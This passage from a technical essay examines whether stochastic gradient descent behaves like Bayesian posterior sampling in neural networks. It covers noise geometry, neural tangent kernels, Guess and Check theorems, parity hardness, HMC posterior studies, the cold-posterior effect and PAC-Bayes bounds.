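Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, asked what SGD samples from if not the posterior. They defined a potential $\Phi$ such that SGD's long-run density is proportional to $e^{-\Phi/T}$, and proved that $\Phi$ equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, the loss is a narrow valley, but if the noise is proportional to curvature, $\Phi$ is a round bowl. SGD then behaves like Bayesian inference with a uniform prior over the weights and $\Phi$ in place of the training loss.

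In the three kinds of image network Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the noise acted in only 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions. If the main axes of the noise are also tilted relative to those of the loss, the weights tend to circulate in closed loops instead of only jittering around a minimum. In an artificial two-dimensional example, they circled a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. To look for loops in a real network, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small one for 100,000 passes through shrunken MNIST images. The movements of its weights contained slow, regular components that random jitter would not produce.

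All of these results describe the long run, and training may stop well before then. Mandt and colleagues note that the time needed to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. If that time is proportional to $e^{h/T}$ for a barrier of height $h$, a barrier of $20\,T$ multiplies it by about 500 million. SGD could then settle into the right distribution around one minimum without ever visiting the others in the right proportions. The choice between minima matters most for generalization, and the theory of a single minimum doesn't cover it. Chaudhari and Soatto are more optimistic, citing a theoretical result suggesting that SGD reaches its long-run distribution quickly with small batches or large steps, though they note that people usually train deep networks for only a few passes.

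### When the noise runs out

For networks that fit their training data exactly, there may be no long-run distribution to reach. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss on example $k$, and $\bar{g}$ the average of these gradients over the $N$ examples. The covariance of the noise is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k g_k^{\top} - \bar{g}\,\bar{g}^{\top} .$$

If a network trained with squared error matches every target exactly, every $g_k$ is zero, so $C$ is zero. SGD then stops at the first exact fit it reaches, even though an overparameterized network usually has a surface of exact fits. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes getting stuck along the flat directions of such a surface as one way SGD differs from a Bayesian learner, whose posterior would spread over the surface.

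Gradient noise can continue after the model fits the training data. With cross-entropy loss, the gradients shrink but never quite reach zero, and randomly changing the labels during training keeps the noise going. Without such a source of noise, the final weights depend on the initial weights and on the order of the batches before the fit. If every step uses the full training set, the initial weights are the only source of randomness.

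Gradient descent can sample the exact posterior through random initialization alone, without any noise during training. One example is a model with output $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, whose weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 1, trained on the single input $(1,1)$ with target 2. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so it brings their sum to 2 and leaves their difference unchanged, with variance 2 across runs. Bayesian conditioning gives the same distribution, because the sum and difference are independent under the prior and fixing the sum therefore doesn't affect the distribution of the difference. The same result holds for any model whose output is linear in its weights, if all the weights start as independent Gaussians with the same variance and training uses squared error.

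### Very wide networks

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that very wide networks come close to this case. As the layers widen, each weight needs to move less and less to fit the data, until the output changes almost linearly with the weights. A quantity known as the neural tangent kernel then controls training:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\, \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_j} .$$

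The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on input $x$ changes the output on input $x'$. In the limit of infinite width, it is the same for every random initialization and stays constant during training.

Consider one training example with input $x$ and target $y$. If $f_0$ is the function the network computed before training, gradient descent with squared error ends at

$$f_\infty(x') = f_0(x') + \frac{\Theta(x',x)}{\Theta(x,x)}\,\big(y - f_0(x)\big) .$$

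Replacing $\Theta$ with $K$, the covariance of the outputs of random networks, would make this formula give an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. The two kernels are generally not proportional, so Lee and colleagues conclude that training many wide networks gives a Gaussian distribution of predictions that isn't the posterior of any probabilistic model. The exceptions they found are networks with no activation functions or biases, for which the kernels are proportional, and networks in which gradient descent trains only the last layer, whose part of the tangent kernel is exactly $K$.

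*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) traced the mismatch to missing variance. The untrained outputs have covariance $\Theta$ in the linear model above, but only $K$ in a wide network. The rest of $\Theta$ comes from the earlier layers, which training also changes. The paper's method adds a random function with covariance $\Theta - K$ to each network and keeps it fixed during training. In the infinite-width limit, each trained network is then an exact posterior sample.

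The size of these effects is easy to calculate for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases. Take a training input with target 1 and a test input of the same length at an angle of 60 degrees to it. If $K(x,x) = 1$, then $K(x,x') \approx 0.61$, $\Theta(x,x) = 2$ and $\Theta(x,x') \approx 0.94$.

| Method | Average test output | Variance | Chance of a positive output |
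|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian inference | 0.61 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Gradient descent on the last layer | 0.61 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Gradient descent on all layers | 0.47 | 0.65 | 72% |
| The same, plus the fixed random function | 0.47 | 1.56 | 65% |

The added function makes the predictions less confident, and in several tests on unfamiliar data it improved on ordinary ensembles. But the resulting posterior is for a different prior, whose covariance is $\Theta$. Gradient descent samples from the posterior under the network's own function prior only if the earlier layers stay fixed.

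*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls the distribution of trained wide networks a "generalized posterior" and treats gradient descent and exact Bayesian inference as different learning algorithms. The two can still agree closely on labels, as Mingard and colleagues found on MNIST, because a label depends only on the sign of the output. In the example, the averages differ by almost a quarter, but the chances of a positive output are 72% and 78%. With thousands of training images, most test images probably have outputs far enough from zero for both methods to give the same label.

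Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation also worked well for networks of practical size, including one modern image classifier. But the approximation leaves out feature learning, because a network with a constant tangent kernel keeps its initial internal features.

### Theorems about Guess and Check

Gradient descent can also be compared with exact posterior sampling at finite width, in models simple enough to analyse. Alexander and colleagues did this for matrix factorization, where the task is to recover a hidden table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments the training data are 15 sums, and the table is 5 by 5 and has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. The learner's answer is a product of $d$ matrices, optionally with an activation function between them. The depth is $d$, and the width is the matrices' inner dimension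 $k$. In this setting, Guess and Check stops once the training loss falls below a set threshold.

Their first theorem is about width. Let "fit" mean that the training loss is below its threshold, and "generalize" that the error on the unmeasured part of the table is below another. For Gaussian weights and activation functions that satisfy $\sigma(-a) = -\sigma(a)$,

$$P(\text{generalize} \mid \text{fit}) - P(\text{generalize}) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right) .$$

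As the network widens, the entries of the product approach independent Gaussian numbers, so the measured entries of the table carry no information about the rest. Fitting the data then becomes no better than ignoring them and drawing the weights once. The same would be true of the threshold unit if it had a uniform prior over all 16 functions.

For comparison, Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier proof that gradient descent with two matrices and no activation function recovers the table with a probability that approaches 1 as width grows. They describe the two results together as the first formal proof that gradient descent can beat Guess and Check. But the proof for gradient descent needs initial weights that shrink very rapidly with width, while the theorem on Guess and Check keeps their distribution fixed apart from the usual scaling. Some of gradient descent's advantage may therefore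 come from starting near zero. The theorem also fixes the training threshold in advance, so it doesn't rule out that Guess and Check would succeed with a stricter threshold at each width.

Peleg and Hein saw no such collapse in image networks, whose accuracy under Guess and Check barely changed with width. One likely reason is that images resemble each other. Even an infinitely wide ReLU network gives correlated outputs on similar inputs (as with the value of 0.61 above), so its output on a training image is still informative about its output on similar test images.

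Depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem assumes a rank-one table, no activation functions, suitable measurements, and a rescaling that keeps the product at a constant size. Under these conditions, the chance that a network found by Guess and Check generalizes poorly falls as $O(1/d)$. When many random matrices are multiplied, one direction dominates. For instance, if each matrix stretched one direction 1.1 times as much as another, 100 of them would stretch it about 14,000 times as much. The product is therefore nearly rank one before any data are taken into account. This prior helps because the true table has rank one, but it would hurt generalization if the table's rows were unrelated.

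In experiments with up to ten matrices, Guess and Check improved with depth and got worse with width, even for an activation function that the theorems don't cover. Gradient descent did well at most widths and depths.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), the work by Buzaglo and colleagues mentioned earlier, gives a more favourable result for classification. It proves that typical networks that fit the training data generalize if a narrow network, the "teacher", produced the labels. Part of the reasoning follows from the definition of the posterior. The teacher's function $f^*$ always fits, so $P(S) \ge P(f^*)$. As in the seven-bit experiments, a function that is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs survives $m$ examples with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$. Averaged over training sets, the posterior probability of all such functions together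 is therefore at most

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^m}{P(f^*)} .$$

The argument also requires that $P(f^*)$ not be too small, even in a network much wider than the teacher. Suppose each weight is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network has 100 more hidden units than the teacher, each with 50 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. A unit whose outgoing weight is 0 contributes nothing to the output, whatever its incoming weights are. Requiring this of all 100 extra units multiplies the probability by $3^{-100}$, a reduction of about 160 bits. Fixing all 5,100 of their weights would reduce it by more than 8,000 bits.

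This result is compatible with the one on matrix factorization, even though a rank-one table also has a narrow teacher. Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed while the width grows. In the count above, every extra unit increases the amount of data needed, so a fixed amount eventually stops being enough.

### Hidden parities

These theorems concern what the posterior favours. Another question is whether any feasible amount of training can find it, and the standard hard case is a hidden parity. Suppose each input has 50 random bits, and the label says whether the number of 1s among ten secret positions is odd. There are

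$$\binom{50}{10} \approx 1.03 \times 10^{10} \approx 2^{33.3}$$

possible sets of positions. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so some 33 bits of evidence are roughly enough to single one out. After 43 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is about 0.001.

Gradient descent learns far less from each example. Its difficulty is easiest to see in statistical-query learners, which receive only averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance $\tau$, and never see individual examples. A gradient is an average of this kind. Different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs, so a query with values between $-1$ and 1 can have a correlation above $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ of them. With $\tau = 0.01$, a query whose answer is zero rules out at most 10,000 of the ten billion candidates, so the learner may need about a million queries.

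Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) recount in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* that a statistical-query learner needs on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples to do slightly better than chance on a parity of $k$ bits out of $n$. For ten bits out of 50, that is $50^9$, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Standard gradient training is conjectured to need a similar number of steps if it uses a fresh batch of fixed size at each step. The formula describes how these numbers grow with $n$ but omits a factor that depends on $k$. It shouldn't be taken as an exact count, since a computer could try all ten billion possible sets of ten bits in fewer steps.

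*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classical lower-bound theorem covers full-batch gradient descent, and that later work extended it to SGD under limits on gradient precision and batch size. The bounds also assume uniformly random inputs and a learner with no hint about which bits matter. Methods that use individual examples can avoid these limits. With noiseless labels, for instance, solving a system of linear equations modulo 2 finds the parity from slightly more than 50 examples.

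Hints can greatly help a model learn. Amani and colleagues gave a billion-parameter language model a chain of parity problems, in which each answer depended on the one before. The model failed to learn the task through ordinary training on 1,024 examples followed by reinforcement learning. It succeeded in under 700 iterations when the researchers first showed it all but the last part of each solution and then gradually hid more.

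Network size also affects how many examples are needed. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, analysed two-layer networks trained with noisy gradients, in which the first layer stays unchanged if those gradients are all zero. They measured a network's effective width by how many of its hidden units do genuinely different things. Up to logarithmic factors, the effective width times the number of examples has to reach about $n^{k-1}$ before the gradients contain any information about the parity, so a wider network can discover it with fewer examples. Once the relevant bits are known, a number of units proportional to $k$ is enough to compute the parity. A network of that size can also discover the parity from about $n^{k-1}$ examples, but with fewer examples discovery can require a far larger network.

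Saddle points, where the loss landscape is almost flat, can obstruct gradient descent even without a high barrier around a bad minimum. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks that can compute parities. They proved that every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global one. But near a saddle point where a parity of $n$ bits is half-learned, the loss falls no faster than roughly the distance moved raised to the power $n/2$. For 50 bits, a step of length 0.1 would lower the loss by about $10^{-25}$.

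Parities give a theoretical reason why $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S) \approx P_B(f \mid S)$ can't hold for every task. The figure of 33 bits assumes a prior restricted to parities, while a network's prior covers many more functions. But small networks can compute parities, which puts a lower bound on a parity's prior probability. If 1,000 eight-bit weights are enough and every value is equally likely, that probability is at least $2^{-8000}$. By the bound above, slightly more than 53,000 examples would then put almost all of the posterior on functions that are wrong less than 10% of the time. If the conjecture is right, gradient descent would not find such a function in any reasonable time. A large enough network would probably memorize the examples instead, ending at a function that fits them but is very unlikely under the posterior. Guess and Check would sample the posterior correctly, but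 it could take up to $2^{8000}$ draws.

### Solutions that samplers miss

Parities are an extreme case, but something similar may happen when the target is an ordinary random network. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer student network learning from random inputs labelled by a teacher with the same architecture. The number of hidden units was proportional to the input dimension $d$, and the number of examples to $d^2$. Using an approximation from physics, they worked out what the ideal Bayesian student would learn. When data are scarce, the student matches only combinations of the teacher's weights. Beyond a certain amount of data, the posterior favours a "specialised" solution, in which individual hidden units align with the teacher's.

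Practical algorithms had trouble finding the specialised solution. For some teachers with binary weights, Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one, got stuck at a worse solution. With Gaussian weights, Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses gradients to make longer moves, could find the specialised solution, but the time they needed appeared to grow exponentially with $d$. Both samplers target the posterior, so their difficulty can't be due to a bias peculiar to gradient descent. For some choices of the teacher's output weights, Barbier and colleagues found the evidence of difficulty inconclusive.

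## Sampling the posterior of full-size networks

Barbier and colleagues could tell that their samplers were missing something because they already knew the right answer from theory. No theory provides that answer for a full-size image or text network, so researchers have to sample its posterior and check the sampler as best they can. The two main attempts, in 2020 and 2021, came from Bayesian deep learning, a field that uses the posterior to make predictions.

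A Bayesian model average is the result of the marginalization that Wilson considers essential to a Bayesian approach. In practice, it averages over $J$ sampled networks with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_J$:

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid S)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} p(y \mid x, \theta_j) .$$

If three sampled networks give the label "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, so their disagreement makes the averaged prediction less certain. The graded likelihood used here is the product of the probabilities that a network gives to the correct training labels. Misclassifying a training image therefore lowers a network's posterior probability but does not reduce it to zero.

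### Wide support and a concentrated prior

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) argues that a good model needs a prior that supports a wide range of functions and favours plausible ones. If the true function is curved, the posterior of a model that contains only straight lines will concentrate on a wrong line. A very large fully connected network can represent almost any function, but it may spread its prior too evenly to learn efficiently from images. A convolutional network is also flexible, but its structure concentrates the prior on functions that suit images.

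On this view, networks can fit random labels because the prior gives such labellings a tiny but positive probability. Wilson and Izmailov showed that a Gaussian process can also fit random labels perfectly on CIFAR-10. It then classified 10.4% of test images correctly, compared with 54.3% when trained on the true labels. The estimated marginal likelihood fell as they randomized more labels, both for Gaussian processes and for a neural network.

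They also found that a convolutional network with random weights gives more strongly correlated outputs for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. Zhang and colleagues had earlier raised a simple classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54% to 71% by first passing the images through an untrained convolutional network. Both results concern untrained networks, so they support the claim about the prior but don't show what SGD does with it.

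Wilson and Izmailov also explain why deep ensembles, which many researchers had treated as a rival to Bayesian methods, can approximate a Bayesian average well. Networks from the same basin often make similar predictions, so adding a second one changes the average little, but separate training runs usually end in different basins. In a small regression problem, their ensemble of 50 networks came closer to a nearly exact posterior average than mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, still call ensembles the gold standard for measuring uncertainty, though a computationally demanding one.

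A large ensemble averages over the optimiser distribution, and a Bayesian model average averages over the posterior. If the two distributions match, so do the averages, but different distributions can also have the same average. For example, one method might label two test images (1,1) half the time and (0,0) half the time, while another labels them (1,0) and (0,1) equally often. Both average to 1/2 on each image, yet they never produce the same function.

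### Colder than Bayes

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested how well the posterior predicts at different temperatures. They sampled from

$$p_T(\theta \mid S) \;\propto\; \big( p(S \mid \theta)\, p(\theta) \big)^{1/T} ,$$

which is the Bayesian posterior at $T = 1$. Setting $T = 1/10$ has the same effect as copying every training example ten times and, for a Gaussian prior, dividing the prior variance by ten. As $T$ approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain.

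They sampled using Langevin dynamics with momentum and small batches, and gave every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1. For ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers, they ran the sampler for 1,500 passes through CIFAR-10 and averaged 27 networks. For a text network on IMDb film reviews, they ran 500 passes and averaged seven.

At $T = 1$, the average made worse predictions than a single network trained by SGD, which reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Temperatures below 1/10 clearly improved the image predictions, and even at $T = 10^{-4}$ the average beat the single network. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this improvement below $T = 1$ the cold-posterior effect. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T = 1$, and found that earlier successful work had used cooling, in two cases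 unintentionally.

To check the sampler, they generated data from the prior of a small network, which guarantees that $T = 1$ is best on average. The sampler agreed closely with a more exact method and did best at $T = 1$. On the full-size networks, neither changing the batch size nor extrapolating to infinitely many samples removed the effect.

In another experiment, Wenzel and colleagues tested whether sampling destroys a benefit that SGD gets from its starting point. They trained a network with SGD, switched to sampling for 500 passes, and then switched back. SGD recovered its earlier accuracy. Peleg and Hein later saw a similar result when they started SGD from networks found by Guess and Check. SGD's advantage in these experiments therefore didn't depend on starting from fresh random weights.

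### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample the posterior. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape of height $U(\theta) = -\log\big(p(S \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big)$. In each round, it gives the particle a random momentum $m$ and follows its motion for many small steps, using the full training set at every step. It then accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$, where $H = U + \|m\|^2/2$ is the total energy. Exact motion would conserve $H$, so the acceptance test corrects only the error from taking finite steps.

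For CIFAR-10, each weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5 (standard deviation $\alpha \approx 0.447$). The researchers followed the particle for a simulated time of $\pi\alpha/2 \approx 0.702$, which would give an independent sample if the posterior were as simple as the prior. At a step size of $10^{-5}$, each sample took 70,248 steps. They ran three chains on 512 specialized chips, discarding the first 50 samples of each chain and keeping the next 240. The run used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

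The experiments used a ResNet-20 without batch normalization, a common technique that makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. They also left out data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of images. All sampling for the table was at $T = 1$. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method's most probable label matches HMC's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

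| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Langevin dynamics with batches | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

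A single SGD network would differ from the posterior average even if it were an exact posterior sample, so the ensemble is the better test. The ensemble matched HMC about as well as Langevin dynamics did, although it was not designed to sample a posterior. A separate HMC chain matched more closely than either. The ensemble's smaller size (50 members, compared with 240 samples in the chain) may explain part of that gap, but the ensemble was also more confident than HMC.

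The methods diverged on photographs that the researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted. The ensemble agreed with HMC on 79.3% of these, while a separate HMC chain agreed on 86.0%. The ensemble was also six percentage points more accurate than HMC. Two methods can therefore look similar on test images that resemble the training images but still favour different functions. The commenter interstice had raised this possibility about the Gaussian process comparisons.

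HMC samples the posterior of a finite network, so this comparison doesn't need the infinite-width assumption behind those Gaussian process estimates. But it compares average predictions rather than how often each method finds each function, and it depends on the chains having explored the posterior. By a standard diagnostic, 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 differed little between chains. Some individual weights differed greatly, however, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out a large region that every chain missed. Barbier and colleagues' results give reason to take this possibility seriously.

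### Why cooling can help

Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence of a cold-posterior effect. On the film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best test accuracy and likelihood. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' image code without data augmentation, the effect disappeared, so they attributed it largely to augmentation. Mirrored and shifted copies of an image add information about which changes leave its label the same, but the usual likelihood averages over the copies as if each image had been seen once. Cooling partly makes up for this by giving the data more weight.

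Augmentation can't fully explain the effect, because Wenzel and colleagues had seen it on film reviews without augmentation. For that task, Izmailov and colleagues used a different sampler and a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, so we can't tell from their result which change mattered. Later work that treated augmentation in a more principled way still found the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with each of the three factors separately.

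Curation makes the usual likelihood wrong in a different way. Suppose a dataset includes an image only if two people independently gave it the same label. If each would say "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, they agree on "cat" with probability 0.81 and on "dog" with probability 0.01, and the image is left out with probability 0.18. The correct likelihood is then the square of the usual one, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood to $T = 1/2$. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation explains only part of the effect.

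Wenzel and colleagues also suspected the prior, because a random ResNet-20 tends to assign nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. Mingard and colleagues found a similar bias toward constant answers in random networks and linked it to simplicity. Wilson and Izmailov reply that the extreme probabilities come from weights that are too large, and that the posterior quickly corrects them. But Wenzel and colleagues saw the effect at each of the several prior variances they tried.

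Sampling from an approximate posterior can produce the effect even when the prior and likelihood are correct, as Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. Take a model with output $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and prior variance 1 for each weight, trained on ten examples at $x = (1,1)$ with noise variance 1. The exact posterior variance of the output at $(1,1)$ is $2/21$. The data constrain only the sum of the weights, so the posterior correlates them, which independent Gaussians cannot represent. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of $1/11$, so the output has variance $2/11$, nearly twice the correct value. Cooling to $T = 11/21$ gives exactly the correct variance at this input. At $(1,-1)$, where the exact variance is 2, the approximate variance is also $2/11$, which is already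 far too small, and cooling reduces it further.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven posterior approximations on three image datasets, using four families of prior, temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$ and no data augmentation. The choice of approximation mattered much more than the choice of prior family, which made little difference. Mean-field methods showed a strong cold-posterior effect, while methods that train several networks together and push them apart showed a weaker one. The study had no exact posterior for comparison and kept the settings within each prior family fixed, so the prior could still be a cause of the effect.

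Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, found that several popular approximations also depart from Bayesian updating in other ways: they update inconsistently and forget old data when new data arrive. A cold-posterior effect measured with such an approximation is therefore weak evidence about the true posterior. Recent work has established that approximation error alone can cause the effect, but nobody has shown how much of it would remain with exact sampling and a correct treatment of augmentation.

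### What a cold posterior would mean for SGD

Colder posteriors could predict better even if SGD samples the posterior at $T = 1$, so their advantage isn't evidence against that hypothesis. Comparing the posterior average with SGD is more informative. The cross-entropy of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average cross-entropy of the individual networks. In the cat example, the averaged prediction has a loss of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, while the three separate losses average 0.88. So if SGD networks were samples from the posterior at $T = 1$, the posterior average should do at least as well as a typical SGD network.

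In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, the sampled posterior performed worse than SGD, so if their sampling was accurate, SGD was not drawing from that posterior. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, the sampled posterior performed better than SGD, as the hypothesis predicts, but many other relationships between SGD and the posterior would give the same result. *Almost Bayesian* suggests a compromise in which SGD approximates a tempered posterior, but its evidence comes from a very small problem.

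The main experiments in both large studies used a different prior from the one set by ordinary initialization. Wenzel and colleagues also drew random networks from a prior with Kaiming scaling, and found that these networks again favoured a few classes. Kaiming initialization gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, which is about 0.0035 for a unit with 576 inputs. The prior variance of 1/5 used by Izmailov and colleagues is 58 times as large. Normalization within the network cancels some of this difference, and Izmailov and colleagues found similar accuracy over a wide range of prior variances. They concluded that the architecture matters more than the distribution of the weights. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar probabilities for individual functions.

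The cold-posterior effect also depends on the graded likelihood. Under the all-or-nothing rule used for $P_B(f \mid S)$, the likelihood is 0 or 1, and raising either to the power $1/T$ changes nothing. Temperature then affects only the prior, and if the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, it multiplies every weight by $\sqrt{T}$. This rescaling doesn't change the function posterior of a ReLU network without bias terms. For such a network, better predictions from colder posteriors with a graded likelihood therefore can't refute the claim that $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S) \approx P_B(f \mid S)$.

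If SGD does follow a cold posterior in some other setting, it gives the evidence more weight than Bayes' rule does. It still adds no functions to those the prior supports, because a function with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability at every positive temperature.

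## PAC-Bayes bounds and what they assume about the prior

PAC-Bayes theorems connect a prior to good generalization without requiring posterior samples. They give an upper bound on a learner's error on new data, based on its training error and how far the result of training departs from a prior. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the bound holds for most training sets. David McAllester introduced these theorems in the late 1990s. Mingard and colleagues describe his first, "preliminary" version as easy to use and understand.

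Let $P(h)$ be the prior probability of a hypothesis $h$, which can be a function or a weight setting. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the share of the $m$ training examples that $h$ gets wrong, and $R(h)$ its error rate on new examples from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, every hypothesis satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}} .$$

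The proof starts with a single hypothesis chosen in advance. The chance that its training error falls below its true error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. A learner picks from many hypotheses, and one of them may fit by luck, so the proof divides the allowed failure probability $\delta$ among them, giving each hypothesis $h$ a share of $\delta P(h)$. Setting $e^{-2mt^2} = \delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root in the bound. The shares add up to $\delta$, so the chance that the gap for any hypothesis exceeds its value of $t$ is at most $\delta$.

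In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior divides the allowed probability of failure among the hypotheses. One has to fix the prior before seeing the data, since otherwise one could assign all of that probability to whichever hypothesis happened to fit. The prior doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, and it can even give the true function zero probability. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is looser.

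### Learners that end at random

McAllester's main theorem covers learners whose result is random, as it is when SGD starts from random weights. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the result. In the form given by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

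$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{m}{\delta} + 2}{2m-1}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is zero if $Q$ equals the prior $P$, and grows as $Q$ concentrates on hypotheses with low prior probability. For the threshold unit with sixteen settings, the divergence is $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ for a learner that always ends at AND and $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ for one that always ends at "always 1". The Bayesian posterior after the example $f(1,1)=1$ doubles the probability of every surviving function, so its divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

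Researchers usually call $Q$ the "posterior", but it doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. The theorem holds for all distributions at once, including those produced by SGD, Guess and Check, or a person choosing the weights. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) describes its posteriors as products of optimization rather than "epistemic belief updates".

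### A bound from the marginal likelihood

For learners that make no training errors, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a tighter version of the theorem, due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger. If $\epsilon_Q$ is the average error of $Q$ on new data, it becomes

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon_Q) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1} .$$

Now let $Q$ be the Bayesian function posterior. Since $P_B(f \mid S) = P(f)/P(S)$ for every function that fits, the logarithm in the divergence is $\ln(1/P(S))$ for all of them, and so is their average:

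$$-\ln(1-\epsilon_B) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1} .$$

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, $\ln(1/P(S)) = 900$, and we want 99% confidence, so $\delta = 0.01$. Then $\ln(2m/\delta) = \ln 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 14.5$, and the right-hand side is $914.5/9{,}999 \approx 0.0915$. The average error is therefore at most $1 - e^{-0.0915} \approx 8.7\%$.

A marginal likelihood of $e^{-900}$, or about $10^{-391}$, is far larger than the $2^{-10{,}000}$ given by a prior that treats all labellings of the 10,000 inputs as equally likely. Under that prior, $\ln(1/P(S))$ is about 6,931 and the bound is 50%, no better than guessing. Such a bound is called vacuous.

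Valle Pérez and colleagues computed such bounds for networks trained on 10,000 images in two classes, using a Gaussian process to estimate $P(S)$. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the bound was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. Both rose as more of the training labels were randomized. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, then derived a high-probability version and ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. Their bound changed in line with the measured error as they varied the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set and the architecture. It reflected the difference between two types of pooling, but not the effects of width or the choice of optimiser.

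### Why this is weak evidence about SGD

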